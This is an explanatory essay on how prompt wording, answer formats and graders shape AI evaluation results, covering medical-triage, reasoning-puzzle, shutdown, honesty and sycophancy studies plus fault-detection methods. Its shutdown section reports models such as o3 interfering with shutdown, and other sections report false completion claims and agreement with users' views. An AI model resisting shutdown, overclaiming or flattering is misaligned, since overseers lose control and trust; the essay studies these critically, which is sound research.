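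For half the vignettes, the team accepted either of two neighbouring levels. They then varied the patient's race and sex, added or left out an obstacle such as poor insurance, and added or left out a misleading remark, such as a friend's opinion that it was nothing serious. That made 16 variants of each vignette and 960 responses in total.

The prompt required ChatGPT Health to give a short explanation, exactly one letter from A to D and a confidence score. ChatGPT Health had to rely only on the information in the message and choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first.

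The 51.6% is 33 of 64 responses to four vignettes. These describe an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), a dangerous complication of diabetes, each with and without findings. ChatGPT Health under-triaged asthma in 28 of 32 responses, but DKA in only 5 of 32. In a supplementary test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, none of its 128 responses under-triaged the patient.

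Pooling the two sets gives 33 of 192, or 17%, which shows how heavily the headline figure depends on asthma. That dependence comes from the choice of items, so even a perfect prompt wouldn't remove it. The pooled figure isn't a better estimate of how often ChatGPT Health fails in real emergencies, because neither set is a sample of the emergencies people bring to it, and the researchers ran the second set more than two weeks later.

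### Which claim the prompt fits

Gizmodo quotes Ramaswamy describing the question behind the study as whether ChatGPT Health will clearly tell someone with a real emergency to go to the emergency room. That question covers people who write in their own words, can answer follow-up questions and receive advice in prose. The study's prompt required the model to choose one of four letters and removed the follow-up questions. It also gave clinical details that few patients could supply, which may have made the task easier, so the mismatches don't all push the result in the same direction.

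The prompt is a much better test of a narrower claim, that ChatGPT Health often picks C for these two conditions when it has an organised description and must pick one of four levels. A clinic that wanted software to sort written referrals into four queues would need to know this.

The journal's *Peer Review File* (2026) shows that a reviewer raised the problem before publication. The reviewer did not think the prompts represented what a patient would write, and suggested letting the model answer freely and mapping its answers to the four levels. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that they had chosen the forced format because it made the marking reproducible. They confirmed that they had tried no other wording, and added to the paper's limitations that open conversation might produce more hedged advice.

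They also argued that their test was, if anything, generous, because real patients describe their symptoms less completely. A randomised trial that Ranji summarises in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* gives this some support. A model's triage advice was accurate when it worked alone, but much less accurate when real people supplied the information. Part of that drop came from people misreading the model's replies, though, and the trial doesn't show how forcing a model to answer with a letter affects its advice. OpenAI objected to the whole design, telling Healthcare Brew (2026) that it does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold.

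### Two replications with opposite results

The most detailed reply is *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* by Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026). An earlier version had a stronger title, which attributed the failure to the format and "not model capability". That version reported only a partial replication, in which five models answered questions about 17 new scenarios that language models had written under a physician's direction. The models scored 63.6% with exam-style instructions and 70.1% when they received patient-style messages and answered freely.

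For one asthma scenario, the researchers kept the medical content fixed and changed only the answer format. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could write prose. The count rose from 6 to 25 for Gemini 3 Flash and from 0 to 25 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats. Requiring a letter answer therefore appears to have caused the failures in three of the five models.

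The revised paper adds a more faithful replication that uses the original 60 vignettes in their reference variant (a white man, with no misleading remark and no obstacle to care). Six models answered each vignette in four formats. A physician compared the patient-style rewrites with the originals, and the researchers replaced eight rewrites that had changed the content or the apparent urgency. Two language models then converted the prose answers into letters.

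| Text of the case | Form of the answer | Answers at an accepted level, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Prose | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style rewrite | Prose | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style rewrite | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

This time, forcing the models to choose a letter changed overall accuracy by only a few points but greatly reduced under-triage of the emergencies. Fraile Navarro and colleagues say that their earlier claim, that natural conversation improves the models' performance, does not hold in general.

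In the case of DKA without laboratory results, for example, the models chose D in all 12 runs when they had to answer the patient-style message by picking a letter. When they answered the same message in prose, one grader counted three of the 12 answers as D and the other counted six. The typical prose answer was to check glucose and ketones now, be seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't get them.

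The graders were told to mark the main recommendation and ignore contingencies, so they often gave this advice a C. But C means seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, which is slower than the advice. For a patient with no way to test ketones, the advice amounts to D. By a keyword count, 60% of all the prose answers recommended more urgent care only under a condition the model couldn't check from what it knew. A single letter can't record conditional advice like this, and because the test uses only one message, it ends before the patient can reply.

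Converting prose into letters could therefore explain much of the 50% in the third row of the table. It can't explain the original 51.6%, because ChatGPT Health chose its letters itself. Having to choose a letter isn't a sufficient explanation either, since six other models given the same instructions under-triaged only 16.7% of the emergency responses.

The models may explain part of that difference. ChatGPT Health was running on a version of GPT-5 mini, while Fraile Navarro and colleagues used leading models through their developers' APIs. The variants may explain more of it, since ChatGPT Health itself under-triaged one of the four reference variants (25%). Even that comparison is fragile, because for asthma without findings, the reference variant was the only one of the 16 that ChatGPT Health sent to the emergency department.

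ChatGPT Health was not available where Fraile Navarro and colleagues work, so they could not test whether answering in prose would have changed its rate. Their design also can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how graders mark it, because each format produced a new answer. Asking a model to write its advice and then choose a letter in the same conversation would make the two answers more comparable.

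The effect also varies between models. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models on patient-style versions of the 60 vignettes. Compared with multiple choice, prose raised accuracy by about 17 points for Gemma 3 4B and lowered it by 10 for Gemma 3 12B. The third model, Qwen3-8B, scored 7 points lower in prose, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

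### What survived the change of format

The six models scored low on the asthma vignette without findings in every format. They chose D in four of 12 runs with the original prompt and two of 12 with the patient-style message and a forced letter. The graders counted almost none of the prose answers as D. So the low marks don't depend on the format, but they may depend on the answer key. The physician who audited the replication did not agree that asthma patients who could still speak in full sentences had to go to the emergency department at once. But the three physicians in the original study had agreed closely on the levels they assigned, and Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay such cases.

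The objection also applies less to comparisons within the original study than to its absolute rates. In the vignettes with two acceptable answers, misleading remarks from friends or family raised the share of responses that shifted to another level from 3.3% to 13.3%. For a patient with suicidal thoughts, all 16 responses included a link to a crisis line when the vignette gave only symptoms, and none did when it also included normal test results. The answer format was the same on both sides of each comparison, so the format alone can't explain the differences, although they might be larger or smaller in ordinary conversation.

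Under-triage also occurs with other prompts. In a separate test of questions about breathing problems, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports between 4 and 11 under-triaged responses out of 50 in high-risk cases, depending on the model. The evidence no longer supports using 51.6% as the rate at which ChatGPT Health would fail people who bring it an emergency. But the 33 recorded responses are enough to show that it can give advice that is dangerously slow by the original physicians' standard.

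A single-message test can be made fairer to a model that would normally ask questions. For *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the researchers required every message to contain all the facts needed to assign the correct triage level. A model then loses little by not asking for more, but the test can't show whether it would have asked a real patient for a missing fact. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend scripting the patient's replies in advance, so that models can ask questions and still all get the same information.

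### Puzzles that were impossible or too long to write out

Both sides of the triage dispute could at least agree that the patients needed some kind of care, but in another dispute some of the tasks had no right answer. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on four puzzles, which they made harder one step at a time. On every puzzle, accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. The researchers saw this as a sign of a basic limit on how far such models can reason.

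That conclusion holds only if the puzzles have solutions and the model has enough room to write them. Alex Lawsen disputed both assumptions in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which credits the model Claude Opus as co-author. He later said he had begun it as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but one of its main objections is mathematical.

In the river-crossing puzzle, actor-agent pairs must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Apple's larger versions used a boat for three, which can't get six or more pairs across, so the models scored zero on impossible puzzles. Those items should not have counted, but they don't explain the failures on smaller puzzles, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet already failed with three pairs, who can cross in 11 moves.

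The objection about length concerned the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n-1$ moves, and the prompt asked for all of them. Apple allowed up to 64,000 tokens. If each move takes about ten tokens, the list alone needs this much room:

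| Disks | Moves | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,600 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,000 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 41,000 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 82,000 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 328,000 |

On these assumptions, failures with 13 or more disks show nothing about reasoning, because even a perfect reasoner couldn't have fitted the answer in. But the models' accuracy had already collapsed by about ten disks, where the answer would have fitted several times over.

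Lawsen also reported that models could write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. This is good evidence that they knew the method, a standard exercise in programming courses, but it doesn't show that they could carry it out move by move. Apple had tested this ability more directly by giving the models the method in the prompt, and they still failed at about the same puzzle size.

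When one wrong move fails the whole answer, a model's score can drop suddenly as puzzles get longer, even if it reasons equally well at every step. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, and its errors are independent, it solves the Tower of Hanoi without a mistake 77% of the time with eight disks, 36% of the time with ten and almost never with 15.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran two of the puzzles for *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). When they used only solvable river crossings, models solved some with more than 100 pairs. Crossings that large need a boat that holds at least four people, and a repeating pattern of trips in that boat can take any number of pairs across, so they are easier than their size suggests. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still went wrong at around eight disks, even when the researchers let them work in stages.

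Apple's Tower of Hanoi results therefore still partly hold after the reruns. The models of early 2025 did make mistakes in long procedures, well before they reached their output limit. But the scores of zero on the impossible crossings and the longest move lists don't support a general limit on reasoning.

### Conflicting instructions about shutdown

Another 2025 dispute concerned a prompt with two instructions that could conflict. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models simple tasks and warned them that a shutdown might come before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade also told it to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in seven of 100. Many people took those seven runs as evidence that the model wanted to preserve itself.

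Rajamanoharan and Nanda, two researchers at Google DeepMind, offered a simpler explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The prompt told the model to complete its tasks and to allow the shutdown, but didn't say which mattered more. When they added a sentence giving the shutdown priority over the tasks, the resistance disappeared in the models they tested.

Palisade's researchers accepted that wording mattered and ran further tests with clearer instructions. They reported that the clearer instructions reduced resistance to shutdown but that some models still resisted, and concluded that ambiguity could not be the whole explanation. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that resistance rates varied widely with the wording and position of the instruction, and reached 97% in some conditions.

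The original prompt is a poor test of whether a model resists shutdown to preserve itself, because a model could also resist only to finish its assigned work. But it is a reasonable test of whether developers can rely on a plain instruction to make a model accept shutdown, because people who write instructions for real systems often forget to say whether that instruction takes priority over the task.

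## When a difference between prompts is not an error

Suppose two researchers each test a model on the same thousand sums like the one about the pens. One writes "Question:" before each sum and the other writes "Q:". The model scores 74% for the first researcher and 70% for the second. Neither has made a mistake, because both prompts are fair tests of everyday arithmetic. The gap is prompt sensitivity. Either researcher would be making an error only if they reported their score as the one any fair prompt would give.

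It is best to decide whether a prompt is acceptable before seeing the scores, because someone who has already seen them will be tempted to call the lower score a bug.

Sensitivity also behaves differently from a wrong prompt when researchers collect more data. If scores on acceptable prompts vary with a standard deviation of $\tau$, and a researcher averages over $k$ of them picked at random, the choice of prompts contributes a standard error of

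$$\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{k}}$$

With $\tau$ at 5 points, a single prompt leaves an error of about 5 points no matter how many items the test has. Averaging over ten prompts reduces the error to 1.6 points, but it can't remove a bug that all ten prompts share.

### How far scores move

The best-known measurements come from Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023). In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, they kept the instructions and worked examples the same and changed only the formatting, such as capital letters, spaces, line breaks and the punctuation after a label like "Passage". Their tool, FormatSpread, searches for a model's best and worst formats, and the difference in accuracy between the two is the spread. It tries candidate formats on small batches of items and runs most of its tests on the promising ones.

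Across 320 formats and 53 tasks, the median spread was 17.1 points for LLaMA-2-70B and 6.4 points for GPT-3.5. On a quarter of the tasks, the spread was at least 29.2 points for LLaMA and 14.8 for GPT-3.5. In one extreme case, a model had to sort passages by the type of stereotype they contained, and replacing the colons after "passage" and "answer" with spaces raised its accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%.

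Sclar and colleagues scored LLaMA and GPT-3.5 differently. For LLaMA, they compared the probabilities of the possible answers. They couldn't get all of GPT-3.5's probabilities, so they checked whether its reply began with the right answer. This difference probably doesn't explain why GPT-3.5 looked steadier across prompts, because checking replies gave even larger spreads on the other models.

A spread is the gap between the highest and lowest scores, so it grows as researchers try more formats. Two formats picked at random will usually differ by less. But the differences were large enough to change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format, the other led by at least 2 points in a different format 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both leads were statistically significant. A significance test on the items therefore does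 not protect against an unlucky choice of format.

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested ten models with 1 to 7.6 billion parameters, trained to follow instructions, on the same 500 items from each of five benchmarks. Each item appeared in five prompts: a plain request, a version with the instruction reordered, one with three worked examples, one with no explicit instruction, and one with a different instruction about the form of the answer. On the two reasoning benchmarks, ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Pro, the fifth prompt asked the model to reason step by step. They left this prompt out of the spread across prompts on every benchmark because it didn't work with their scoring on ARC-Challenge.

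| Benchmark | Smallest spread among the ten models | Median | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 2.8 points | 28.3 | 91.6 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.8 | 18.9 | 53.8 |
| AG News (what is a news story about?) | 23.6 | 46.0 | 75.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 4.6 | 9.8 | 56.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions, ten options) | 1.4 | 10.8 | 26.0 |

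These spreads are large for a set of only four prompts, and larger models didn't reliably have smaller spreads. On SST-2, Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters) had a spread of 8.4 points, while Mistral-7B (7.2 billion) had a spread of 50. The study tested only ten models, so it could have missed a moderate effect of model size.

The smallest spreads may be noise. If a model's true accuracy were 80% on all four prompts, chance alone would produce an expected spread of up to about 4 points on 500 items. A small spread isn't always a good sign, since a model that guesses on every prompt also scores about the same on each.

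A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, trained to reason before answering, has the largest spread on all five benchmarks. Karmakar and Chatterjee allowed only 32 tokens for each reply to the four prompts. A model that starts by reasoning would often run out of tokens before it gave an answer, so the spread may reflect that limit more than the model's ability to handle different wordings.

A spread measures sensitivity only if every prompt in the set is acceptable. The prompt without an explicit instruction is arguably unacceptable, because a model that isn't told what to do with a film review may do something other than rate it. If that prompt produced the lowest scores, part of the spread would be a wrong-prompt error, but the published spreads don't show which prompt scored lowest.

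### How much of it comes from scoring

The step-by-step prompt that Karmakar and Chatterjee left out shows how a grader can make wording appear to affect accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, their five main models averaged 79.6% on the other four prompts and 14.2% on this one, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The scoring program looked for the answer letter at the start of the reply, but the models followed the prompt and began with their reasoning, opening with words such as "Let" or "First".

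Karmakar and Chatterjee then rescored the same replies with a program that searched for phrases such as "the correct answer is", and the average rose to 75.5%. When they instead added "Final answer:" to each reply and made the model choose a letter, the average reached 80.8%, so grader error had caused nearly all of the drop.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the sensitivity in earlier studies had the same kind of cause. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. They scored the replies with conventional methods where available, and also had another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether each reply matched the official answer.

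On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 templates under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With Gemini as the judge, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The rankings of the four open models also became more stable, with the average correlation between pairs of templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order every time.

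A scoring program can do almost as well as a model judge if its developers anticipate different ways of writing the same answer. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the program recognised equivalent expressions, and the rankings were almost as stable as when Gemini graded the answers (0.959 against 0.965). Rigid scoring caused the problem elsewhere, and model-based grading is only one way to fix it.

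The argument is convincing for these models on ARC-Challenge but less so on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. There, the correlation for the same four open models rose from 0.15 to only 0.50. Adding three stronger commercial models raised it to 0.90, partly because models that are far apart in ability are easier to rank.

For each benchmark, human annotators also checked one model's replies to 50 questions. The model was either right with all 12 templates or wrong with all 12 on 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, but on 52% of the GPQA Diamond questions. So on nearly half the GPQA questions, changing the template changed whether Gemma-2 got the answer right. An overall score can stay steady while this happens, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others, but a single posted failure may depend on the template.

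Hua and colleagues didn't rerun the 2023 experiments, so their results don't show how much of the 17-point median for LLaMA-2-70B was due to scoring. On multiple-choice tests, their comparison also changes both the grader and what is graded. The conventional method compares the probabilities of the answer options, whereas the judge grades the model's written reply. Both can be legitimate measurements, and a model's results may vary less between prompts on one than the other.

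### What the model is allowed to answer

Some changes to a test's wording also change what the test measures. Bronder (2026), in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, studied this with a text adventure. The language model GLM-5.2 plays with a limited number of moves and can stop by giving a verdict on its quest. Claude Haiku 4.5 describes the scenes and turns the player's words into game commands. The game ends automatically when the quest is finished, so a player who stops and declares the quest complete is always wrong.

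At first the only verdicts were "complete" and "unreachable", and 38 of 40 games ended with one of them. Bronder then added a third verdict, "incomplete", and ran the same four game worlds again. This time 28 of 40 games ended with "incomplete" and 7 with one of the original two.

The two-verdict version could show which verdict the model tends to give when it has to choose, but not that the model overclaims, because that version didn't allow "I don't know" as an answer.

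The size of the change is harder to interpret. Bronder added the third verdict together with a new rule telling Haiku to choose the weaker claim when the player's words were ambiguous, so some of the change may have come from Haiku. The two sets of games also ran at different times. And GLM-5.2 may have chosen "incomplete" because it could never count as false.

In another comparison, Bronder added one sentence explaining that declaring the quest complete doesn't complete it, and what does. False verdicts fell from 18 of 59 games to none of 58. But the players also stopped to give a verdict much less often, in 10 games instead of 43. Among games with a verdict, false ones fell from 18 of 43 to none of 10. If the old rate of 42% still applied and the games were independent, the chance of no false verdicts in ten games would be about 0.4%. The games shared six worlds, so the evidence is weaker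 than that figure suggests, but the explanation probably reduced the share of verdicts that were false as well as the number of verdicts.

A change in how Haiku described the remaining budget comes closer to ordinary prompt sensitivity. The players gave one of the two strong verdicts in 23 of 60 games when the budget was given as a plain number, and in 9 of 60 when it was described as a lantern burning down. Bronder noticed this pattern only after the experiment and treats it as a hypothesis. The two versions also didn't always give the same information, because Haiku contradicted the true figure in about 10% of the lantern descriptions, nearly always by making the budget sound smaller.

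These results come from a single system, with one player model, one narrator and one game world, and Bronder doesn't expect the effect sizes to carry over to other systems. The study is good evidence that a test's design can produce apparent dishonesty, but it doesn't show how often that happens in other honesty tests.

### Fixed, best or average

When several prompts are acceptable, researchers need a rule for combining the scores into one result. They can use the same prompt for every model, use each model's best prompt, or average over many prompts. In this invented example, which of the two models scores higher depends on the rule.

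| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Best prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 74% | 72% | 70% | 74% | 72% |
| Model B | 62% | 85% | 60% | 85% | 69% |

Model A scores higher on average, but Model B scores higher if each model gets its best prompt. With a single fixed prompt, A scores higher on prompts 1 and 3, and B on prompt 2. These rankings can differ even when every score in the table is accurate, so "A is better than B" is incomplete until the researcher says which comparison it refers to.

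**One fixed prompt** supports a claim about how a model performs under stated conditions. It suits a company whose software will always send the same instructions, and it allows comparisons with earlier results. Biderman and colleagues maintain lm-eval, a widely used evaluation library that gives each test a default prompt. They prefer whatever procedure the developers of large models agree on, partly because outsiders can't rerun many of those models, so they have to copy the developers' setup for a fair comparison.

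A fixed prompt may suit one model better than another. Biderman and colleagues tested two models from 2023, Falcon-7B and Mistral-7B, on ARC-Challenge in two common formats. When the models had to choose a lettered option, Mistral scored 72.4% and Falcon 25.9%, a lead of 46.5 points. When the software compared the probabilities of the answers themselves, Mistral scored 50.1% and Falcon 40.2%, a lead of 9.9 points. If each model is given its better format, Mistral leads by 32.2 points.

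People can also train models to fit a fixed format. Biderman and colleagues report that people fine-tuned models to match the format of a public leaderboard, down to the characters that separated parts of the prompt. This could raise a model's score without improving the ability the score was supposed to measure.

**The best prompt for each model** is a better basis for claims about capability. If Model B gets 85% with a prompt that doesn't give away the answers, its 60% on another prompt is poor evidence that it lacks the skill. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) recommends using each model's best prompt for developers building a model into a particular application, since they can choose the instructions. The search has to be equally thorough for every model, and the winning prompt has to be scored again on new test items, because the highest score in a search is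 partly due to luck.

**An average over many prompts** supports a claim about people who will write their own instructions. Mizrahi and colleagues think developers should report this average when they present a new model. They tested 16 open models on tasks with about 175 to 240 wordings each. When each model got its best wording on a rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7B tied for first place at 74%, but it averaged only 17% over all the wordings. The model could have satisfied someone who had tuned the prompt, but would usually have disappointed someone who typed a request in their own words. Hua and colleagues would suspect that some of the low scores may have been correct answers that the scoring program couldn't read.

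An average also depends on how common each prompt is. The table gives all three prompts equal weight, but if half of all users wrote something like prompt 2 and a quarter wrote something like each of the others, Model A would still average 72% and Model B would rise to 73%. Researchers rarely know these proportions. Paraphrases written by another model, like most of those Mizrahi and colleagues used, may not resemble what users type.

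For some claims, even the average score is too generous. If a developer says that a model gives safe advice however people phrase the question, the claim should be judged by the lowest score among the acceptable prompts, even if the average is high.

Mizrahi and colleagues also propose a combined score for products that handle many kinds of task. It multiplies a model's best score by 1 minus the gap between its best and its average. Model A gets $0.74 \times 0.98 = 0.725$ and Model B gets $0.85 \times 0.84 = 0.714$, so A scores slightly higher. The combined score favors models that perform well and consistently across prompts, but it is harder to interpret because 0.725 isn't a share of correct answers. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a benchmark for Italian, reports the combined score alongside the best and the average, so readers can choose the one that suits their purpose.

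### A missing phrase that explained little

A difference between two prompts isn't necessarily the cause of a difference in their results. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic tested models for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated view. In each test, a user gave a short biography and then asked a question. Even a model with no training as an assistant was much more likely to choose the answer that matched the user's opinion.

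This surprised a blogger, who couldn't see why a base model would predict that the assistant in the text would be so eager to agree. The blogger ran one of Anthropic's question sets on several OpenAI models and got very different results. The base model davinci gave the agreeing answer an average probability of 53.7%, where 50% would mean no preference.

A reader then noticed that Anthropic's prompt began the assistant's reply with "I believe the best answer is", whereas the blogger's went straight to the choice of option. This was a real mismatch for an attempt to reproduce Anthropic's result. It could plausibly have affected the result, since much smaller changes had large effects on some models in the experiments by Sclar and colleagues.

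The blogger restored the phrase and ran the test again. Davinci's figure rose to 56.7%, with a 95% interval from 56.0% to 57.5%. The figure for davinci-002, a newer base model, fell from 53.5% to 52.6%. The phrase may have had a small effect on davinci, but neither model came close to the strong preference Anthropic had reported.

Another reader questioned how the blogger had measured agreement. The blogger had averaged the probability of the agreeing answer, while Anthropic had counted how often that answer was the more likely one. Switching to Anthropic's method gave very similar results.

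That left differences between the models themselves. One suggestion was that Anthropic's supposed base model had already been trained somewhat to imitate a helpful assistant, but an Anthropic researcher had said that it hadn't. Another was that the two companies had trained their models on different text, since people agree with each other much more on some websites than on others. Someone would have to run both companies' base models through the same script to find out whether the different results came from the models or from a remaining difference between the tests.

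## How to detect both errors

Someone who has the prompts and transcripts can find many of these faults in an afternoon. Seven checks, roughly in order of cost, cover most of them:

1. Print the exact text that the model receives.
2. Run a few items with known answers.
3. Reproduce one published score.
4. Look for odd patterns in the scores.
5. Read a random sample of transcripts.
6. Trace every case from the candidate pool to the reported total.
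7. Change one suspected fault and rerun.

### Before the main run

Researchers should run the first three checks before the main run, when bugs are easiest to fix. They should print the prompt after the software has filled in the variables and added the chat template. This would have exposed the swapped arguments in the MIT study. Printing the longest item also helps, since truncation affects only long inputs.

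A printout can't show whether the prompt is a fair test of the claim, and it may be incomplete. An agent (a model that uses tools over many steps) gets its instructions from the benchmark, the software around the model and the model's provider, so it can be hard to reconstruct everything it received (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*). Text that arrives later also matters. Researchers discovered only afterwards that error messages in AgentHarm, a safety test for agents, included a folder name, "/benchmark/", which revealed that the task was a test (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*).

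Items with known answers test the grader as well as the prompt. The researcher can check that the grader accepts the official answers, including when they are reworded, and rejects blank or wrong ones. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes a question in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", although the prices in the question had two decimal places. A handful of items is enough to reveal a fault that affects nearly all of them, but if a fault affects 5% of items, ten random items have only a 40% chance of including one.

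Reproducing a published score with the same model and settings can reveal a large mistake that nobody thought to look for. If the published score is 72% and the new one is 45%, the two evaluations differ somewhere. A match is weaker evidence, because both studies may have used the same faulty software. The published score may also be wrong. *Do a sanity check on your experiments*, by the computer scientist Reiter, describes a project that tried to reproduce experiments from five papers and found problems such as code bugs or misreported numbers in all five.

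### Odd patterns in the scores

A score well below chance, such as LLaMA-30B's 15% in the MIT study, usually points to a formatting or grading fault. On 200 questions with four options each, guessing gives 25% with a standard error of about 3 points, so a score below 19% would be surprising.

Sudden jumps between similar models, large numbers of unreadable answers, and results that are too good are also worth checking. When a student showed Reiter a simple model with 100% accuracy on a difficult task, he suspected contamination. In another case, two systems had identical scores because of a bug in the preparation of their outputs. For agents, Dubois and colleagues suggest checking successes that took suspiciously few steps, and models that solve hard tasks while failing easy ones.

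None of these signs proves a fault, and a faulty evaluation can still produce a plausible score. Kirgis and colleagues list two examples. A scoring bug in HCAST, METR's collection of software tasks, led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Overly strict marking in CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5.

### Searching for faulty items with statistics

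Patterns across many models can reveal faults in single items. If weak models pass an item that strong models fail, the answer key may be wrong. Truong and colleagues turned this idea into a method. They assume that a test measures one ability, which the total score summarises. From this they derive the Rasch model, in which the chance that model $i$ answers item $j$ correctly is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i - z_j)}}$$

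where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $z_j$ the item's difficulty. Greater ability raises the chance of success on every item, so results on any two items should tend to rise and fall together across models. An item that goes against the others breaks the assumption.

The researchers measured this in three ways: how closely results on an item follow the total scores, how strongly they correlate on average with results on every other item, and whether those links are stronger than chance would produce. They used results from 40 to 91 models on each of nine benchmarks. For each benchmark, they ranked the items by average correlation and had reviewers, including two licensed medical professionals and a native Thai speaker, check the 50 most suspicious.

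On the best of the nine benchmarks, 42 of the 50 flagged items (84%) had real flaws. *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), an article by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, incorrectly gives 84% as the figure across all nine. The 84% is the share of flagged items that were faulty, not the share of faulty items that the method found. An earlier review of GSM8K had labelled 88 of 997 items invalid, so 50 flags could have caught at most 57% of them. No single measure found all 88. However, the expert who checked the flagged items found 16 faulty ones that the earlier review had missed.

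Faulty items can change a ranking. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third lowest on GSM8K before revision and second highest afterwards. Grading may explain much of this. Among the first 100 items, reviewers judged about 30 invalid, and 93% of those had a grading fault rather than a bad question or key. A model that writes its answers in a form the grader rejects will lose marks on many items. The change in score may have been less dramatic than the change in rank, because the leading models are nearly perfect on GSM8K and a few items can separate the top from the bottom.

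The method needs results from many different models, and the researchers recommend 60 to 80 from at least ten organisations. It can flag a sound item that tests a different skill, and it cannot flag an item on which every model gets the same mark. The only way to find out how many faults remain among the unflagged items is to check a random sample of them.

### How many transcripts to read

Suppose a share $f$ of all transcripts contains some fault. The chance that $n$ randomly drawn transcripts are all clean is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $f$ gives approximately

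$$f \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If 60 random transcripts show no fault, the fault rate is therefore below about 5% with 95% confidence. If one of the 60 does show a fault, the limit rises to just under 8%.

This rule assumes that the reader notices every fault. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) extends it to readers who miss some. If a reader catches a share $s$ of faults, the chance of finding none is $(1-sf)^n$. To rule out a 5% fault rate, a perfect reader needs 59 clean transcripts, one who catches 80% needs about 75, and one who catches half needs about 120. The table applies the same formula to other sample sizes.

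| Clean transcripts | Highest plausible fault rate if the reader catches every fault | If the reader catches 80% | If the reader catches half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 17% | 28% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 6.1% | 9.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% |

Sixty clean transcripts don't rule out a fault rate just under 5%, which can move a score by almost 5 points, so they are not enough to defend a 2-point lead. The transcripts also have to be drawn independently. Reading ten runs of each of six randomly chosen tasks gives 60 transcripts, but if the faults are in the tasks themselves, six clean tasks only rule out a fault rate above about 39%.

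A hand-picked sample can't support a limit on the fault rate, however large the sample is. Suppose a study has 1,000 transcripts, and the 200 longest all lost their final answer at the token limit. A reader who picks 60 short transcripts because they are quicker to read will find none of these faults, although the fault rate is 20%. Random samples of 60 would miss every faulty transcript less than once in 600,000 draws. The formula works for random samples because every transcript has the same chance of being picked, whether or not it has a fault.

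Choosing transcripts deliberately is still a good way to find faults quickly. Dubois and colleagues recommend looking at runs that nearly passed or nearly failed, runs that hit a limit, and tasks where repeated attempts gave different results. Researchers can read these in addition to the random sample, as long as they estimate the rate from the random sample alone. They can also sample suspicious transcripts more heavily and correct for it afterwards. Mohl and colleagues did this by weighting each transcript by 1 divided by its chance of selection, which requires knowing that chance.

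### Checking the passes as well

The sample has to include answers that the grader marked right. For example, if 140 of 200 answers are correct, the grader might mark 7 of those wrong and 3 of the 60 incorrect answers right.

| Correction | Answers counted as right | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 133 + 3 = 136 | 68% |
| Failures only | 140 + 3 = 143 | 71.5% |
| Failures and passes | 140 | 70% |

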